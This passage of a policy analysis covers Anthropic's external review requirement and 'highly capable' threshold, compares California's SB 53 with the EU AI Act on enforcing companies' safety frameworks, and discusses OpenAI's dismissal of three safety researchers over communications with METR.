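Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the RSP has required outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic promised to appoint reviewers who know AI safety research well, have incentives to be candid about the company, and have no major conflicts of interest. The reviewers must receive the Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish a comprehensive review of its reasoning. When Anthropic announced the rule, it said its current models did not require such a review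 but that it was already running pilots.

The rule depends on whether Anthropic has "highly capable" models, a term that version 3.4 ties to the automation of AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible reason.

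Anthropic defines double the pace as two years' progress in one year. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two years at that rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so meeting the definition would take an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

Anthropic itself decides whether its models have met the threshold. In November, METR found that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for the same danger, which shows that informed people can be unsure about such judgements.

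The reviewer again mainly examines the company's account of risk. But Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for problems. A later compliance reviewer could use these logs to establish when a test took place and on which model. Anthropic describes this plan as a public goal, not a hard commitment.

### What the law requires in California and the EU

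In 2024, no law specifically required AI companies to follow their own frameworks. California's SB 53 now requires this of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

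| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Duties since 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| What companies must publish | Their framework and, by the time they deploy a new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
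| Whether a company must follow its own framework | Yes, explicitly | Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to it; the Act itself requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Who can demand evidence | The state attorney general, through an investigation or lawsuit | The European Commission, which can require documents and evaluate the model itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

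For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's would be $600 million. The EU also gives its regulator more direct ways to obtain evidence. California's law, SB 53, requires no independent audit, although companies must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

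For models above its computing threshold, SB 53's definition of deployment would have settled some of the earlier arguments about timing. A model counts as deployed once third parties can use it, unless they are given access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google could hardly have justified publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 22 days late by calling the model "experimental". Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to companies looking for flaws in their own software would probably have counted as deployment, whether or not it was "public".

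A company that ran an internal test after the deadline in its framework would be breaking the law, but the attorney general would find this harder to detect. SB 53 also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that can point to an ambiguous sentence in its framework might use that exception to defend its statements, but the exception doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

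Companies can still change their frameworks, but SB 53 requires them to publish and explain the new version within 30 days of a material change. They can also choose which document to use for legal purposes. Anthropic treats the RSP as voluntary and handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised that framework as weaker than the RSP and lacking binding provisions on internal deployment. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

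If Calvin is right, Anthropic could legally break any promise in the RSP that it had left out of the other document. A prosecutor might argue that the RSP is also a frontier AI framework, because SB 53 defines the term broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A court ruling on this would give companies a clearer idea of which promises legally bind them.

As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided a case under either law about a company's failure to follow its framework. The Midas Project's claims against OpenAI remain accusations, and no court has ruled on what "in conjunction with" required for GPT-5.3-Codex. Congress could replace the state rules before anyone tests them in court. Mowshowitz reports that a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, would have overridden significant parts of state law.

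### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inside access also depends on employees feeling free to talk to the reviewers. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

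Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and it had published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

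OpenAI disputed this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have been authorised to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI's rules did not allow him to share. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and the terms of METR's access to judge whether he did, and whether dismissal was proportionate. None of the public statements shows that OpenAI broke its safety framework.

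The three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. Their fear is reasonable even if OpenAI was right about the rules, because employees who don't know exactly what was forbidden will tend to hold back more than the rules require. OpenAI could reduce this without revealing secrets by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator.

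Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Failing to follow the company's own framework now counts as a violation. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among the recipients the law covers, so employees who deal with them depend largely on the company's rules about what they may share.
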